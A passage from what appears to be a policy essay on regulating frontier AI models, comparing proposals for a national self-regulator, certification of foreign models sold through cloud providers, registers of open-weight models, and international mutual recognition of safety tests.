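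That is an honest response to poor measurements, but it has the same weakness as certification in the chemical industry, because a developer could have excellent procedures and still produce a dangerous model. An AI regulator would probably have to test each model for a few severe dangers and check how the developer monitors it between tests.

### Developers abroad and models that anyone can download

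Three days after Hassabis published his plan, the Chinese startup Moonshot released Kimi K3, which Claims Journal described as rivaling more expensive US models. David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, blamed China's progress partly on American demands for government approval of AI models. A national self-regulator therefore has to show that it will do more than slow down the developers it covers.

Hassabis says his framework could apply to any frontier model, wherever it comes from and whether or not its weights are public, but he does not explain how. Thomas would make foreign developers follow the rules without giving them votes or seats on the board. He is surely right that Congress would never let a Chinese company help test the hacking abilities of an American model.

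Thomas would regulate the companies that bring foreign models to American customers. Cloud providers and resellers could offer a foreign model only if the self-regulator had certified the US version. A hospital that bought an AI service through a large cloud provider would then get some protection even if the developer was in Beijing. Thomas admits that a determined individual could still get around the controls, but he expects business customers to account for most use and much of the risk.

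Open-weight models are harder to control because anyone with suitable hardware can download and run them without a provider, and can retrain them to remove their safeguards. Thomas proposes that the supervisor keep a register of approved open-weight models and test them at public expense. A company that deployed one would have to declare, under threat of a penalty, that it had not weakened the safeguards or made the model more dangerous.

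This could work for a bank or a software company with customers and a legal department, but it would do little against a criminal group running a model on its own machines. If open-weight models trail the best closed ones by three months, keeping a dangerous closed model off the market might delay that group's access to the same ability by only about three months. The delay would still give hospitals and software companies time to repair their systems, if someone told them what to repair.

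Google proposes that, in the long run, each country test its own companies' models and recognize other countries' approvals. Mutual recognition would spare developers from repeating the same tests in every market, but a country with lax testing could then approve models for all the others. It would also require an agreement with China to cover the leading open-weight models. Nguyen and colleagues would reserve seats for allied governments from the start, since officials in Brussels or Tokyo may not trust a body that American companies pay for.
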